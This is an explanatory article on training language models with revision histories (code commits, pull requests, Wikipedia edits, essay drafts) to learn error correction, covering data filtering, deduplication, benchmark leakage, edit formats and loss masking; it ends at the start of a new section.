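# Training language models on revision histories so that they correct their own work

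## What revision histories record and what models might learn from them

A revision history is an ordered record of the versions of a text or program. Version control software keeps one for code, Wikipedia keeps one for every article, and a writer who saves each draft under a new name creates one too. Researchers have used these records to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. They hope that a model that has learned how people correct their work will get better at correcting its own.

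This hope starts from a gap in ordinary training data, which consists mostly of finished work. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022), in *PEER*, write that developers train language models "to generate only the final result". They attribute this partly to the use of web crawls, the main source of training text, from which edit histories are hard to recover. Code training sets have had a similar gap. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, gives the example of a five-year-old file, utils.py, with 30 versions, each about 95% identical to the one before. For most of the past decade, training sets took a single snapshot of each project, so they included only the latest version of utils.py. Newer training sets include the history, so the file appears 30 times.

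A snapshot leaves out the mistakes that somebody noticed and removed. A finished file, for example, contains the line of code that works but no trace of an earlier line that crashed. Some finished text does include corrections, such as newspaper errata and forum posts in which users say that their first answer was wrong. A revision history, by definition, contains both the old version and the new one.

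### What the records contain

A commit is one saved change to a code repository (the collection of files that makes up a project), with a short message describing it. Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, a chapter from the guide to the most widely used version control program, takes its examples from a tiny project called simplegit. On 17 March 2008 its author, Scott Chacon, saved a commit with the message "Change version number". The log lists an identifying checksum, the author's name and email address, the date and the message. On request it also prints the diff, a compact description of which lines differ between two versions:

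```
- s.version = "0.1.0"
+ s.version = "0.1.1"
```

The minus sign marks the line that was removed, and the plus sign marks the line that replaced it. The versions of the file before and after the commit form an edit pair, which a developer can use as input and target in training. Nothing in this commit explains why the number went up, presumably because Chacon, who knew the reason, saw no need to write it down.

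Revision histories omit many intermediate edits as well as the reasons for changes. A programmer may work for hours between two commits and rewrite the same line several times, but the history keeps only the last version. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories*, give the example of a developer who changes a value from 5 to 4.9, decides that it should be more precise, changes it to 4.89 and then commits. The history records only the change from 5 to 4.89. To measure how often this happens, they installed a logging tool in the code editors of 24 Java developers and recorded 1,652 hours of work. Among the 15 developers whose commits the tool could follow, later edits overwrote 37% of code changes before the next commit, so version control never stored them. Of these lost changes, 78% were real changes to the code; the rest undid something or switched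 a piece of code off or on.

This loss matters for a model that is supposed to catch its own mistakes, because the errors that people catch fastest, within seconds of making them, are the least likely to reach a commit. A commit also doesn't guarantee that the new version works. In the same study, 24% of the changes that developers committed had not been tested.

A pull request proposes a set of commits for a project's maintainers to merge. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the parts: a conversation with the description and comments, the commits, the results of automated checks such as tests, and a diff on which reviewers can comment line by line. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example with placeholder names. A user files an issue (a bug report) because a program crashes on a single sequence of text,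 although it handles batches of several. A developer responds with a pull request that changes how the program reads the dimensions of its input. A maintainer comments that the new form is safer and merges it.

This record is richer than a bare commit because it contains the bug report, the fix and a reviewer's opinion of the fix. However, the bug report is in the issue, which is separate from the pull request. Anyone who collects only the pull request misses the report and gets a description of two short sentences, one of which refers to the bug by its number. A merged fix can also be wrong. In the example, the new lines avoid the original crash, but the program fails a little further down, where it still expects a two-dimensional input. The example is invented, but real maintainers approve faulty fixes too.

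Maintainers sometimes "squash" a pull request, combining all its commits into one to keep the project's history tidy. GitHub warns that this loses information about who made which change and when. The project's main history also loses any mistakes that the developer committed and then fixed before the merge.

Wikipedia's page histories have one row per edit. According to Wikipedia's *How to read an article history*, each row has links for comparing versions, the date, the editor, sometimes the letter m for a minor edit, and sometimes an edit summary. The page's sample history shows two editors, Mik and Reb, quarrelling on 27 January 2006. At 13:03 Mik restores what the summary calls a "neutral-tone version". At 13:30 Reb reverts to an earlier first paragraph, and at 13:36 Mik edits again, complaining that nobody has yet offered a rational argument. A later version is therefore not necessarily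 better, and a model trained on the edit pairs from 13:03 and 13:30 could learn to make a change and then undo it.

Edit summaries are optional, and according to the same page, editors very occasionally claim to be reverting vandalism when they are doing something else. *Edisum* (2024) examined a sample of 100 English Wikipedia edits from August 2023. About 80% of the summaries described what the editor had changed, but only 30–40% addressed why. About 35% were misleading, generally because they were too vague or mentioned only part of the edit. Schick and colleagues use edit summaries as stand-ins for a writer's plans and explanations, but call them noisy. They add that many paragraphs cite no source. A factual correction may therefore be recorded without the evidence that prompted it.

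One person usually writes all the drafts of a text, which makes drafts the closest human analogue to a model revising its own answer. *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022) contains three drafts of an essay on self-driving cars from each of 86 people, most of them students. In one example, a writer who needs a place where electronic communication is limited changes "China" to "North Korea". The drafts don't show whether the writer had come to think China was a mistake or just a weaker example. A trained annotator compared the two drafts and labelled the change as one of evidence, so the stated purpose is the annotator's inference. The revisions were also not spontaneous, because each participant received written feedback from an expert before starting the second draft.

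Keystroke logs record some of the changes that saved drafts miss. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) logged the typing of ten computer science graduate students for four months, across five papers. The log includes repairs as small as changing "expct" to "aspect", which saved drafts would rarely show. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. Annotators attributed only 0.7% of the logged actions to correcting scientific content, such as a wrong number or equation, compared with 11.5% to clarity and 1.4% to fixing grammar or syntax. Anyone who wants to teach error correction from revision histories therefore has to find the corrections among many other kinds of changes.

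### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program runs the model over existing text and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", training raises the probability of "Canberra" after the first five words. For a text of tokens w₁ to wₙ, training tries to make the following quantity small:

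loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to one token, given all the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model assigns every correct token a probability of 1.

Next-token prediction works on any sequence of tokens, including revision histories. A developer can write out an old version of a file, then the commit message, then the new version, and training on that sequence will teach the model to produce the new version from the other two. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (Reid and Neubig, 2022) describes a model that assigns a probability to the whole series of versions, starting from a blank page, with each version depending on those before it, whereas a standard language model assigns a probability only to the final document. In the paper's example, based on Wikipedia's description of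 the dog, one step replaces "descended from" with "domesticated descendant of". Ordinary training on the finished article would include the new phrase but not the edit that introduced it.

Developers train language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large and mixed body of text. Midtraining continues on a smaller body of data chosen for certain skills, such as programming. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs, typically good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score can simply be whether the tests pass.

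Models can learn from revision histories at more than one stage of training. Zhu and colleagues start from a pretrained code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and midtrain it on about two million pull requests (17.7 billion tokens). They then fine-tune it on roughly 75,000 examples that split a repair into finding the right file, finding the right place in it and writing the change.

The training stage affects whose mistakes the model learns from. Errors in human records are human errors. A model trains on its own errors only if developers feed its outputs back into training. Reinforcement learning always does this, but SFT does so only if the developer builds examples from the model's outputs.

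### Four separate claims

The idea that revision histories could teach models to correct their own work, and so make them easier to supervise, bundles together four claims:

1. Training on revision histories teaches a model to edit.
2. The editing skill carries over to errors in the model's own output.
3. A model that corrects its own errors also says that it was wrong.
4. These corrections and admissions help people supervise work that they cannot fully check.

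Each claim can fail while the ones before it hold, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

The claim about editing is the most natural of the four, since the records consist of edits. Editing includes external correction, in which a model fixes an error in text attributed to someone else. For instance, a pupil pastes in an essay that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the model changes it to Canberra. Even so, training on revision histories doesn't guarantee that a model learns to edit, because when successive versions are 95% identical, it can predict most of the new version by copying the old one.

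Self-correction means that a model finds and fixes an error in its own output, with no outside signal that the error is there. For example, a model might add up a restaurant bill and get 84 euros, then recheck the items without being asked and change the total to 94. Skill at correcting text written by others may not be enough for this, even though a wrong sum is wrong whoever wrote it. People make different mistakes from models, such as typing "expct", and many of the revisions in these records began with a prompt from outside, such as a bug report or an expert's feedback. A model can also fix an error in a user's text and miss the same error in its own answer, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a "blind spot".

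A retraction is a model's unprompted statement that something it has just said is wrong. For example, a model recommends the 9:15 train, then adds that the 9:15 doesn't run on Sundays and that its advice was mistaken. If it had switched to a later train without comment, it would have corrected itself without retracting anything. It could also retract the 9:15 without offering a correction, if it had no other train to suggest. Revision histories look like poor material for learning to retract. A diff shows a new line replacing an old one but contains no admission of error, and two editors can correct each other repeatedly without either admitting a mistake. When the message accompanying a revision does mention an error, the error is often someone else's.

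Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. For example, a shop owner who cannot read code might have a model write the program that calculates sales tax. The owner can ask a second model to look for faults and produce an invoice with a wrong total, then check that invoice with a calculator. Retractions from the first model might also help by showing the owner what to check. They would help much less if the model retracted only errors the owner would have spotted anyway, or if it withdrew correct statements so often that the owner stopped paying attention. If the model corrects itself silently, the program improves, but the owner never learns how often the model gets things wrong.

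## Selecting and cleaning the records

Most entries in a raw code history have little to do with correcting errors. Many are automatic updates, changes to documentation or proposals that nobody merged. Developers therefore have to choose which changes to train on, and the choice affects what a model learns and how far its test scores can be trusted. Zhu and colleagues describe their pipeline, Clean-PR, in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

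### From raw pull requests to edit examples

The raw data was 16.4 million pull requests (about 8.6 terabytes) from 274,000 GitHub repositories. Only 18.6% were usable. About 38% changed no source code in the main programming languages, 25% appeared to come from bots, and 24.5% had been neither merged nor approved. The original file or the diff was missing in 14%, and the recorded change failed a validation check in 4%. These groups overlap, since a bot's pull request may also be unmerged.

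The pipeline recognises bots by username. It drops accounts whose names begin or end with "bot", along with known services such as Dependabot, which opens pull requests to update the libraries a project uses. It also drops records whose titles contain words such as "bump", "dependency" or "release". These rules are easy to apply but crude. They would treat a person with the username jtalbot as a bot, and would drop a real repair titled "Fix failure to release file lock" because it contains the word "release".

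Username rules also miss some machine-written code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) distinguishes pull requests that disclose an AI agent's involvement from "silent" ones that don't, and a filter on usernames would probably miss the silent ones. The numbers may be large, since *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a dataset of nearly a million agent pull requests from 2025. A recent "human" revision history may therefore contain many errors made by language models, though generally not by the model being trained.

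Lock files, which are automatically generated lists of the exact library versions a project uses, are another source of clutter. Updating one library can change thousands of lines in them. Clean-PR has a list of permitted file types for each language and discards the whole pull request if it touches anything else. The Python list doesn't include the ".lock" extension, so Clean-PR discards a Python bug fix that also updates a ".lock" file. The Rust list includes it, so Clean-PR keeps a similar Rust fix but puts only its source files into the training example.

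Requiring a merge or an approval filters the records by the maintainers' judgement. This is reasonable, although refusal is a weaker sign of poor quality than one might expect. In the study of infrastructure code, an estimated 28.7% of refused human pull requests were never intended to be merged (the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 14.5% to 42.9%). The pipeline also requires text that explains the change, so it drops records with titles under 10 characters or descriptions of 20 characters or fewer.

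Even a longer description may give only the number of the bug report, as in the invented pull request in the previous section. Clean-PR searches titles and descriptions for these references, including ones like "fixes 4288", then fetches the report's title and text and adds them to the example. The model can then learn to repair code from a user's complaint, whereas the developer's description often reveals part of the solution.

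Next, the pipeline rebuilds the two states of the code. It puts the original files in a temporary repository and applies the recorded diff to get the new ones. If the diff doesn't apply, the pull request is out. The program then rewrites the change as a search block and a replacement:

```
Search for:
    bsz, src_len = mask.size()

Replace with:
    shape = mask.shape
    bsz, src_len = shape[0], shape[-1]
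```

An ordinary diff locates a change partly by line number, which a language model can easily get wrong. A search block locates the change by quoting the text to be replaced, so that text must occur only once in the file. If the line above appeared in two functions, the pipeline would add neighbouring lines until the block was unique.

In the last check, a program applies the search and replace blocks to the original file and rejects the example if the result differs from the new file, even by a single space. Passing means that the conversion lost nothing, but the new code may still not work, because the pipeline runs no tests. The invented repair above, for example, would pass even though it is faulty.

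Zhu and colleagues then removed pull requests that changed more than five source files, cut very long files down to the parts around the edits, and took at most 2,000 pull requests from any one repository.

| Stage | Pull requests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw collection | 16,408,886 | not given |
| Filtered and converted | 3,050,939 | 46.4 billion |
| At most five source files changed | 2,751,937 | 29.7 billion |
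| Format and length limits | 2,585,778 | 22.0 billion |
| At most 2,000 per repository | 2,015,708 | 17.7 billion |

The final set covers 12 programming languages, with Python the largest at 19%. The limit of five files makes the examples easier to learn from, but it gives the model few examples of repairs that span a whole project.

Other teams' filters vary widely in strictness. *Seed-Coder* (2025) selects mainly by repository, requiring at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance, and keeps 74 million commits. Filtering cut CommitPack, another commit dataset, from 4 terabytes to 2 gigabytes. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) applies stricter criteria because it aims for tasks that a program can check by running tests. Filtering by repository and by the text of the linked issue reduces its 29.5 million pull requests to 33,049, about one in 900. The paper also presents a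 larger set of pull requests with no linked issue, for which a language model wrote the missing problem description. Because that model had seen the solution, it could leak hints into the description, and this set is released as a lower-confidence resource.

### What cleaning did for SWE-bench scores

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real GitHub issues. A model gets an issue and the repository as it stood at the time, and must produce a change that resolves the issue. Zhu and colleagues tested on two subsets, Lite (300 issues) and Verified (500), and gave each model one attempt per issue. All the models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

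| Training | Lite, % resolved | Verified, % resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| Midtraining on conventionally prepared pull requests, then fine-tuning | 15.7 | 20.4 |
| Midtraining on Clean-PR, Python only, then fine-tuning | 22.3 | 27.8 |
| Midtraining on Clean-PR, 12 languages, then fine-tuning | 24.3 | 30.6 |

The headline gains of 13.6 and 12.3 points are relative to the standard instruction-tuned model. The third row is a better test of the cleaning because it applies the recipe of an earlier code model, StarCoder2, to the same raw collection and yields almost the same amount of text (17.4 billion tokens). Clean-PR scores 8.6 points higher than that row on Lite and 10.2 points higher on Verified. Its Python portion alone, with 3.8 billion tokens, also clearly outperforms the conventional set.

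The two recipes differ in filtering, edit format and the use of linked issues, and Zhu and colleagues varied the last two separately on the Python data. Going back to ordinary diffs lowered the Verified score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues lowered it to 25.7%. They didn't run a version that changed only the filters, so we don't know how much removing bots and configuration files contributes.

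The benefit appeared in more than one test set-up. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, midtraining on Clean-PR raised the score from 54.1% to 59.8%, while the conventional set lowered it to 47.6%. When the model worked as an agent, choosing its own actions over many turns, midtraining on Clean-PR raised its Verified score from 19.5% to 24.7%.

Part of the fine-tuning data comes from a model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Qwen model which files needed changing, collected its wrong answers, and mixed those files into the training examples with the target "No changes needed". They did something similar with irrelevant stretches of code. This raised the Verified score from 27.4% to 30.6%. Learning what to leave alone would matter for self-correction too, since a model that rewrites its correct answers can make them wrong. But the model's mistakes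 here are in choosing where to make changes, and the faulty code comes from people. In all of these repair tests, the model also receives an issue reporting that something is wrong, so the scores measure external correction.

### Why histories repeat themselves

Cleaning of this kind removes unsuitable changes, but the files in the remaining changes still consist mostly of text that didn't change. Chopra measured this in a random sample of 306 public repositories and a hand-picked set of 25 mature ones. All the versions of all the files together contain 19 times as much text as the current code in a typical repository, and 89 times as much in a mature one. New text makes up only 8.7% of a changed file in the typical repository and 1.9% in the mature one.

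The arithmetic is easiest to see for a single file. Suppose that utils.py has 400 lines of 10 tokens each, and that programmers edit it 30 times, each time replacing 20 neighbouring lines (5%) with 20 new ones. Together with the original, that makes 31 versions. A developer could store them in several ways:

| What goes into the training set | Tokens | Share that is new text |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 4,000 | 100% |
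| All 31 versions in full | 124,000 | 8% |
| 30 edit pairs, whole files | 240,000 | 2.5% |
| 30 edit pairs, 16 lines either side of the change | 31,200 | 19% |

The 30 edits added only 6,000 tokens in total. The other 234,000 tokens in the whole-file edit pairs are either unchanged text or deleted lines, so a model trained on the full pairs spends much of its training learning to copy.

Chopra didn't train any models, so the effect of the repetition is an estimate based on earlier research into exact copies, which found that text becomes less useful with each repeat. If near-copies behave the same way, reading a file 26 times is about as useful to a model as reading 13 fresh ones.

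The usual remedy for repetition is deduplication. The simplest kind compares checksums and removes identical files, which does nothing here because every version differs a little from the rest. Near-deduplication instead breaks each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens. For two files A and B, it estimates

overlap = (sequences found in both A and B) / (sequences found in A or B)

and groups the files if the overlap reaches a threshold, commonly 0.7. It then keeps one file from each group. In the example, neighbouring versions of utils.py have an overlap of about 0.9. The first version is linked to the second, the second to the third, and so on, so all 31 end up in one group even if the first and last have almost nothing in common. One version survives.

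The software determines which version of a file is kept. The widely used script that Chopra tested keeps whichever version comes first in its input, regardless of date. If the order were random, the current version in the example would have a one in 31 chance of being kept. Real files tend to have fewer versions, which improves the odds, but the script still kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature set. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised both figures to 94% and added very little text.

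An outdated version may contain a bug that somebody has since fixed. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) traced the files in The Stack v2, a large public dataset of code, through the histories of their own and other projects. They found a newer version for 17% of the files, and in 17% of those cases the update was a bug fix, judging by keywords in the commit message. That is about 3% of the dataset, or some 17 million files whose copies in the dataset lack a known fix.

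For a corpus of complete files, it therefore makes sense to deduplicate across versions and keep the newest. Doing this to a corpus of edits would leave no edit pairs, so the developer should keep every version and cut down the unchanged text instead. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a training set that included the whole file for each commit only 20% of the time. Otherwise it included a window of between 0 and 32 lines around the change, to avoid using too much computing power on learning to copy. However, a window may leave out something the edit depends on, such as a function defined 200 lines earlier.

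Clean-PR's format saves a similar amount without cutting most files. It shows the original code once, followed by the search and replace blocks, which average 59 lines, compared with 1,078 lines for the code. Loss masking can also be used to leave unchanged tokens out of the training objective, but it still requires processing them.

StarCoder's developers also discarded about half of all changes of one or two lines. This seems a poor choice for teaching error correction, since many bug fixes are that small. Chopra argues that a one-line fix is just what a coding agent needs to learn, and would rather adjust which tokens count in training than which commits are included.

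### Benchmark answers in the training data

Repetition also makes it harder to keep test answers out of the training data. SWE-bench consists of bugs that maintainers have already fixed, so the answers are in the public histories of 12 repositories. A model trained on those histories may resolve an issue by recalling the fix. A higher score after training on revision histories could then reflect better editing, recall of the fixes, or both.

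Suppose edit 22 to utils.py is the fix for a benchmark issue. The new lines stay in versions 23 to 30 unless somebody rewrites them, so deleting version 22 leaves eight copies. If each edit is stored as a pair of whole files, before and after, the fix appears 17 times, once in the pair for edit 22 and twice in each of the eight later pairs. Across 2,229 SWE-bench issues, Chopra found the fix in a median of 18 later versions on the project's main line of development, and 24 when other branches were included.

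Deduplication doesn't reliably remove fixes that should be kept out of the training set. A script that keeps the newest version of a file such as utils.py keeps the fix, and one that ignores dates may keep it too. Developers need to search separately for the text of each fix in every version that reaches the training set. A list of banned repositories helps, but it misses copies in projects with other names.

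To limit leakage, Zhu and colleagues excluded the SWE-bench repositories, files identical to any version in the test set, and examples that shared a sequence of 15 tokens with a benchmark fix or closely resembled an issue description. They also checked whether the model did better on issues that resembled its Python training data. It resolved 25% of the 100 most similar issues and 31% of the 100 least similar, the opposite of what we would expect from leakage.

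That is fairly good evidence that the midtraining data didn't leak answers, but it doesn't rule out leaks in the base model's earlier training data. This is a real concern for SWE-bench. Chopra cites research in which models, given only the text of an issue, identified the right files more often for SWE-bench issues than for others. An earlier leak would affect every row of the results table, so it can't easily explain the differences between rows. It could still raise all the scores, and midtraining on similar material might make the leaked answers easier to recall.

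### When the later version is worse

Sometimes the new version is worse than the old one and the people who maintain the record undo it, so the new version is not always the one to imitate. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) covers 47 language editions, in which other editors reverted 7–8% of edits overall and 28% of anonymous ones. The rate also depends on the community. On Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project for structured data, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) reports a revert rate of 19% for English and 3.7% for Swedish.

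A revert doesn't prove that an edit was bad. For instance, Wikipedia blocks the anonymity network Tor, and *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) points out that editors may revert good contributions made through Tor just because they break that rule. Reverts are easy to find, though, because they usually restore an earlier version of the page exactly. *Wiki-Reliability* (2021) uses a flag in Wikimedia's data to drop every reverted revision. This removes the vandalism but also the repair, because the versions before and after the vandalism are identical.

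For code, the measured revert rate depends heavily on how one counts reverts. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 11.5% of merged human pull requests were reverted within 90days, compared with 6.1% to 14.5% for five AI coding agents. But it counts a pull request as reverted if a commit with a revert-like message touches the pull request's most-changed file, so the figures can include reversals of someone else's work.

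Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later bug fixes that touched the same files within 30 days, and found candidates for 14.7% of human merges and 20.9% of agent merges. They then had a language model, which they had checked against human annotators, judge whether each candidate repaired the earlier change. This reduced the rates to 2.34% for human merges and 3.68% for agent merges. Their results also rank the agents differently from Kraishan's. OpenAI's Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes in Takerngsaksiri's study, but the lowest revert rate of the five agents in Kraishan's data.

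Many faults take longer than a month to surface. To find them, researchers often start from a bug fix, look at the lines it removed, and attribute the bug to the commit that last changed those lines. In *ApacheJIT*, Keshavarz and Nagappan (2022) used this method on 14 projects and labelled 26% of 106,674 commits as bug-inducing, ranging from 14% to 61% by project. They cite 8% and 13% for two other large projects, QT and OpenStack.

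The method tends to label harmless commits as the source of bugs, even after the filtering that Keshavarz and Nagappan applied. Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*, give an example in which a programmer moved a line from one file to another and that commit was labelled as the source of the bug, though the line was already faulty. They corrected 355 labels in the JIT-Defects4J dataset, which was supposed to be cleaner because it builds on manual labelling. *Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning* (2024) counts 2,332 defective commits among that dataset's 27,319, or 8.5%. For an ordinary project, the share of defective commits is probably closer to a tenth than a quarter, though neither figure includes undiscovered bugs.

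A commit that introduces a bug may still improve the program, for example by adding a feature that mostly works. A modest share of bug-introducing commits may be tolerable when a model is trained to imitate edits. They do more harm if a developer labels the new version in every edit pair as better, because the label is wrong whenever the commit made the program worse.

Waiting before training on a change would catch some of the bad ones. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fixes made within 30 days, and about half of them came in the first week. Other corrections take much longer. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) examined three classes of Linux patches and found that 2.81% of patches in one class and about 0.3% in the other two were explicitly reverted. In one of those two, the median revert came after 250 days.

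A version with a bug is a bad training target but a good input when the next version repairs it, so a developer should not delete every faulty version. Ideally, the developer would drop the edit that introduced the bug and keep the edit that fixed it. Fixes are fairly easy to recognise because programmers tend to mention them in the commit message. Finding the edit that introduced the bug is harder because the method for assigning blame is unreliable.

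## How a model is trained to predict a change

After selecting the changes, a developer must decide whether the model should predict the new version in full, a short description of the difference, or the whole series of versions. This choice affects how often the model's edits work and whether the model learns to make the mistakes in the revision history.

### Scoring the whole history

Suppose that a text went through n versions. Call the blank page x₀, the first version x₁ and the finished text xₙ. Where an ordinary language model scores only xₙ, Reid and Neubig score the whole series, X:

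p(X) = p(x₁ | x₀) × p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor, p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁), is the probability of version i given all the versions before it. Reid and Neubig call the product the edit likelihood.

For example, someone writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and then changes "Sydney" to "Canberra". If a model gives the first sentence a probability of 0.001 and the correction a probability of 0.2, the edit likelihood is their product, 0.0002. The writer could also have reached the final sentence in other ways, such as writing "Canberra" straight away. The probability of the final sentence is the sum of the edit likelihoods of all the histories that end in it, so it is at least as large as the edit likelihood of any one of them.

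Because of the first factor, training that raises the edit likelihood makes the model more likely to write "Sydney" as well as more likely to correct it. A developer who wants only the correction has to leave that factor out.

Whole histories are too long to process in practice. Reid and Neubig's model, EditPro, sees the current version and a compressed form of up to two earlier edits. It first labels each token as one to keep, delete, replace or insert after, and then writes new words where the labels call for them. (Schick and colleagues' PEER, by contrast, writes a short plan in words before it edits.) To measure how well EditPro predicts real edits, they used edit perplexity:

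edit perplexity = exp(−log p(X) / (number of edit labels + number of new tokens))

A lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options.

| What the model sees | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 57.3 | 34.2 |
| Current version and one earlier edit | 53.9 | 30.9 |
| Current version and two earlier edits | 50.8 | 29.5 |

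Giving the model earlier edits therefore helped, by 11% on Wikipedia and 14% on code. Crowdworkers also rated its edits as more natural when it was given one earlier edit, at 3.2 out of 5 instead of 2.5. However, a natural edit isn't necessarily an improvement. In one sample, EditPro replaced most of a sentence about Europe with gibberish and partly restored it in the next step, because it had learned both vandalism and reverting from Wikipedia.

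EditPro also learned to leave text unchanged. Wikipedia editors keep about 82% of tokens from one version to the next, and the model chose "keep" so consistently that Reid and Neubig had to lower that label's probability to get varied edits.

### One bug fix in four formats

Most developers train on single edits instead of long histories, and they can write the same edit in several ways. Suppose that utils.py, the invented file of 400 lines and 4,000 tokens, has a bug in the third line of this function, which is line 212 of the file:

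```
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        result += prices[i]
    return result
```

Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the loop skips the first price. Changing the 1 to a 0 fixes this. Line 90 contains an identical loop, in a function that counts how often the price rose. That loop should start at 1 because it compares each price with the one before.

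A model could write out the whole corrected file. It could also write a line diff:

```
@@ -212 +212 @@
-    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
+    for i in range(0, len(prices)):
```

A search/replace block would have to include the line above the loop, since the loop itself occurs twice:

```
Search for:
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):

Replace with:
    result = 0
    for i in range(0, len(prices)):
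```

The last option is to move a cursor through the text, as the model in *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) does. Each move covers a power-of-two number of tokens, up to 512. The model would need nine moves to go back 1,885 tokens from the end of the file to the faulty number. It would then delete the 1, insert a 0 and stop.

| Format | Approximate tokens | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole new file | 4,000 | High cost, and accidental changes to other lines |
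| Line diff | 35 | Wrong line number |
| Search/replace block | 45 | The quoted text occurs in several places, or nowhere |
| Cursor actions | 12 | The cursor stops in the wrong place |

The whole file looks like a poor choice on token counts alone, but models handle it well. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the same Python edits in different formats and averaged its results over five sets of scores for editing and bug fixing:

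| Format | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 48.7 |
| Whole program | 57.1 |
| Line diff, changed lines only | 14.1 |
| Line diff with three lines of context | 33.2 |
| Quoted text, shortest unique passage | 45.7 |
| Quoted text with at least three lines of context | 54.4 |
| Quoted text, whole functions | 57.3 |

Fine-tuning on line diffs made the model worse. It could presumably still work out many of the fixes but got the line numbers wrong. Printing line numbers next to the input code raised the two line-diff scores, but only to 31.1% and 37.7%.

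An error of a single line can ruin an edit. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, studied a related format in which the model specifies which ranges of lines to copy from the old version. Randomly shifting otherwise correct references by at most one line cut the share of perfect results from 100% to 15%.

An edit that quotes the text it replaces doesn't need line numbers, but the quoted text may match more than one place. When Liu converted correct edits to search/replace form and applied them, between 81% and 94% gave the right result, depending on the dataset. The rest failed because of this ambiguity. The search blocks in Clean-PR's training data are always unique, but a trained model can still write one that is too short to be unique.

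If the program that applies the edit rejects ambiguous edits, the fix is lost. If it picks the first match, it will change line 90 of utils.py, break a function that worked and leave the bug in place. Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, used a program that picks the first match, and trained two small models to edit files in the programming language Dart. The larger model's code passed an automatic error check 90% of the time when it rewrote the whole file, but 50% when it made a series of search/replace edits. Among the edit runs that finished normally, 80% passed if every search text was unique, and 17.5% passed if any search text matched more than one place.

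Even on the tasks where the edits needed no guesses, rewriting the file did better (92% to 80%), so guessing doesn't explain the whole difference. Andrejev found that search/replace was competitive mainly for small changes that took only a few steps.

Aider's *Editing format*, part of the documentation for a coding assistant, describes whole-file output as the easiest format for a model but warns that it uses many tokens and may limit how large a file the model can edit. But for short files, other formats save few tokens. Among 20,602 Python edits described in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026), the median new version has 204 tokens and the median edit changes 26. Quoting the surrounding code can easily use up the tokens saved by not rewriting the whole file. On problems with more than 300 tokens of input, Cheng and colleagues measured an average output of 648 tokens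 for whole programs and 613 for quoted text with three lines of context. Models that had learned to choose the shorter format each time needed 433 to 482 tokens.

These results make error correction harder to test, because a model can detect an error and produce the right fix but still fail by putting the fix in the wrong place.

### Reading an error without learning to write it

To learn a correction, a model has to see the error. But the ordinary training loss covers every token, including the wrong ones. Loss masking deals with this by giving each token a weight m of 1 or 0:

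loss = −[m₁ log p(w₁) + m₂ log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + mₙ log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

A token with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the loss, so the model isn't directly trained to write it. The token stays in the input, where it can affect later predictions.

A record might show a writer typing "Sydney", deleting it and typing "Canberra". Without masking, the model learns all three actions, including typing "Sydney". If the developer masks "Sydney", which excludes it from the training loss, the model still sees the word but learns only to delete it and type "Canberra". For an ordinary edit pair, the developer can mask the entire old version.

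The reasoning for masking is convincing, but the measured benefit is uncertain. Diab trained small models on text in which 5% of the tokens came with a deliberate mistake that was immediately deleted. Measured with GPT-2, an older language model, the perplexity of the trained models' output was 25.6 with masking and 28.5 without. However, an exact repeat of the masked run gave 27.5, so much of the gap could be chance. The two models also deleted repeated tokens equally often.

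Masking would probably matter more for errors that are hard to spot, because a model that learned to write them would often fail to delete them afterwards. Researchers who pretrain models on wrong reasoning steps followed by corrections also have to decide whether to mask the wrong steps.

### Histories built backwards from finished text

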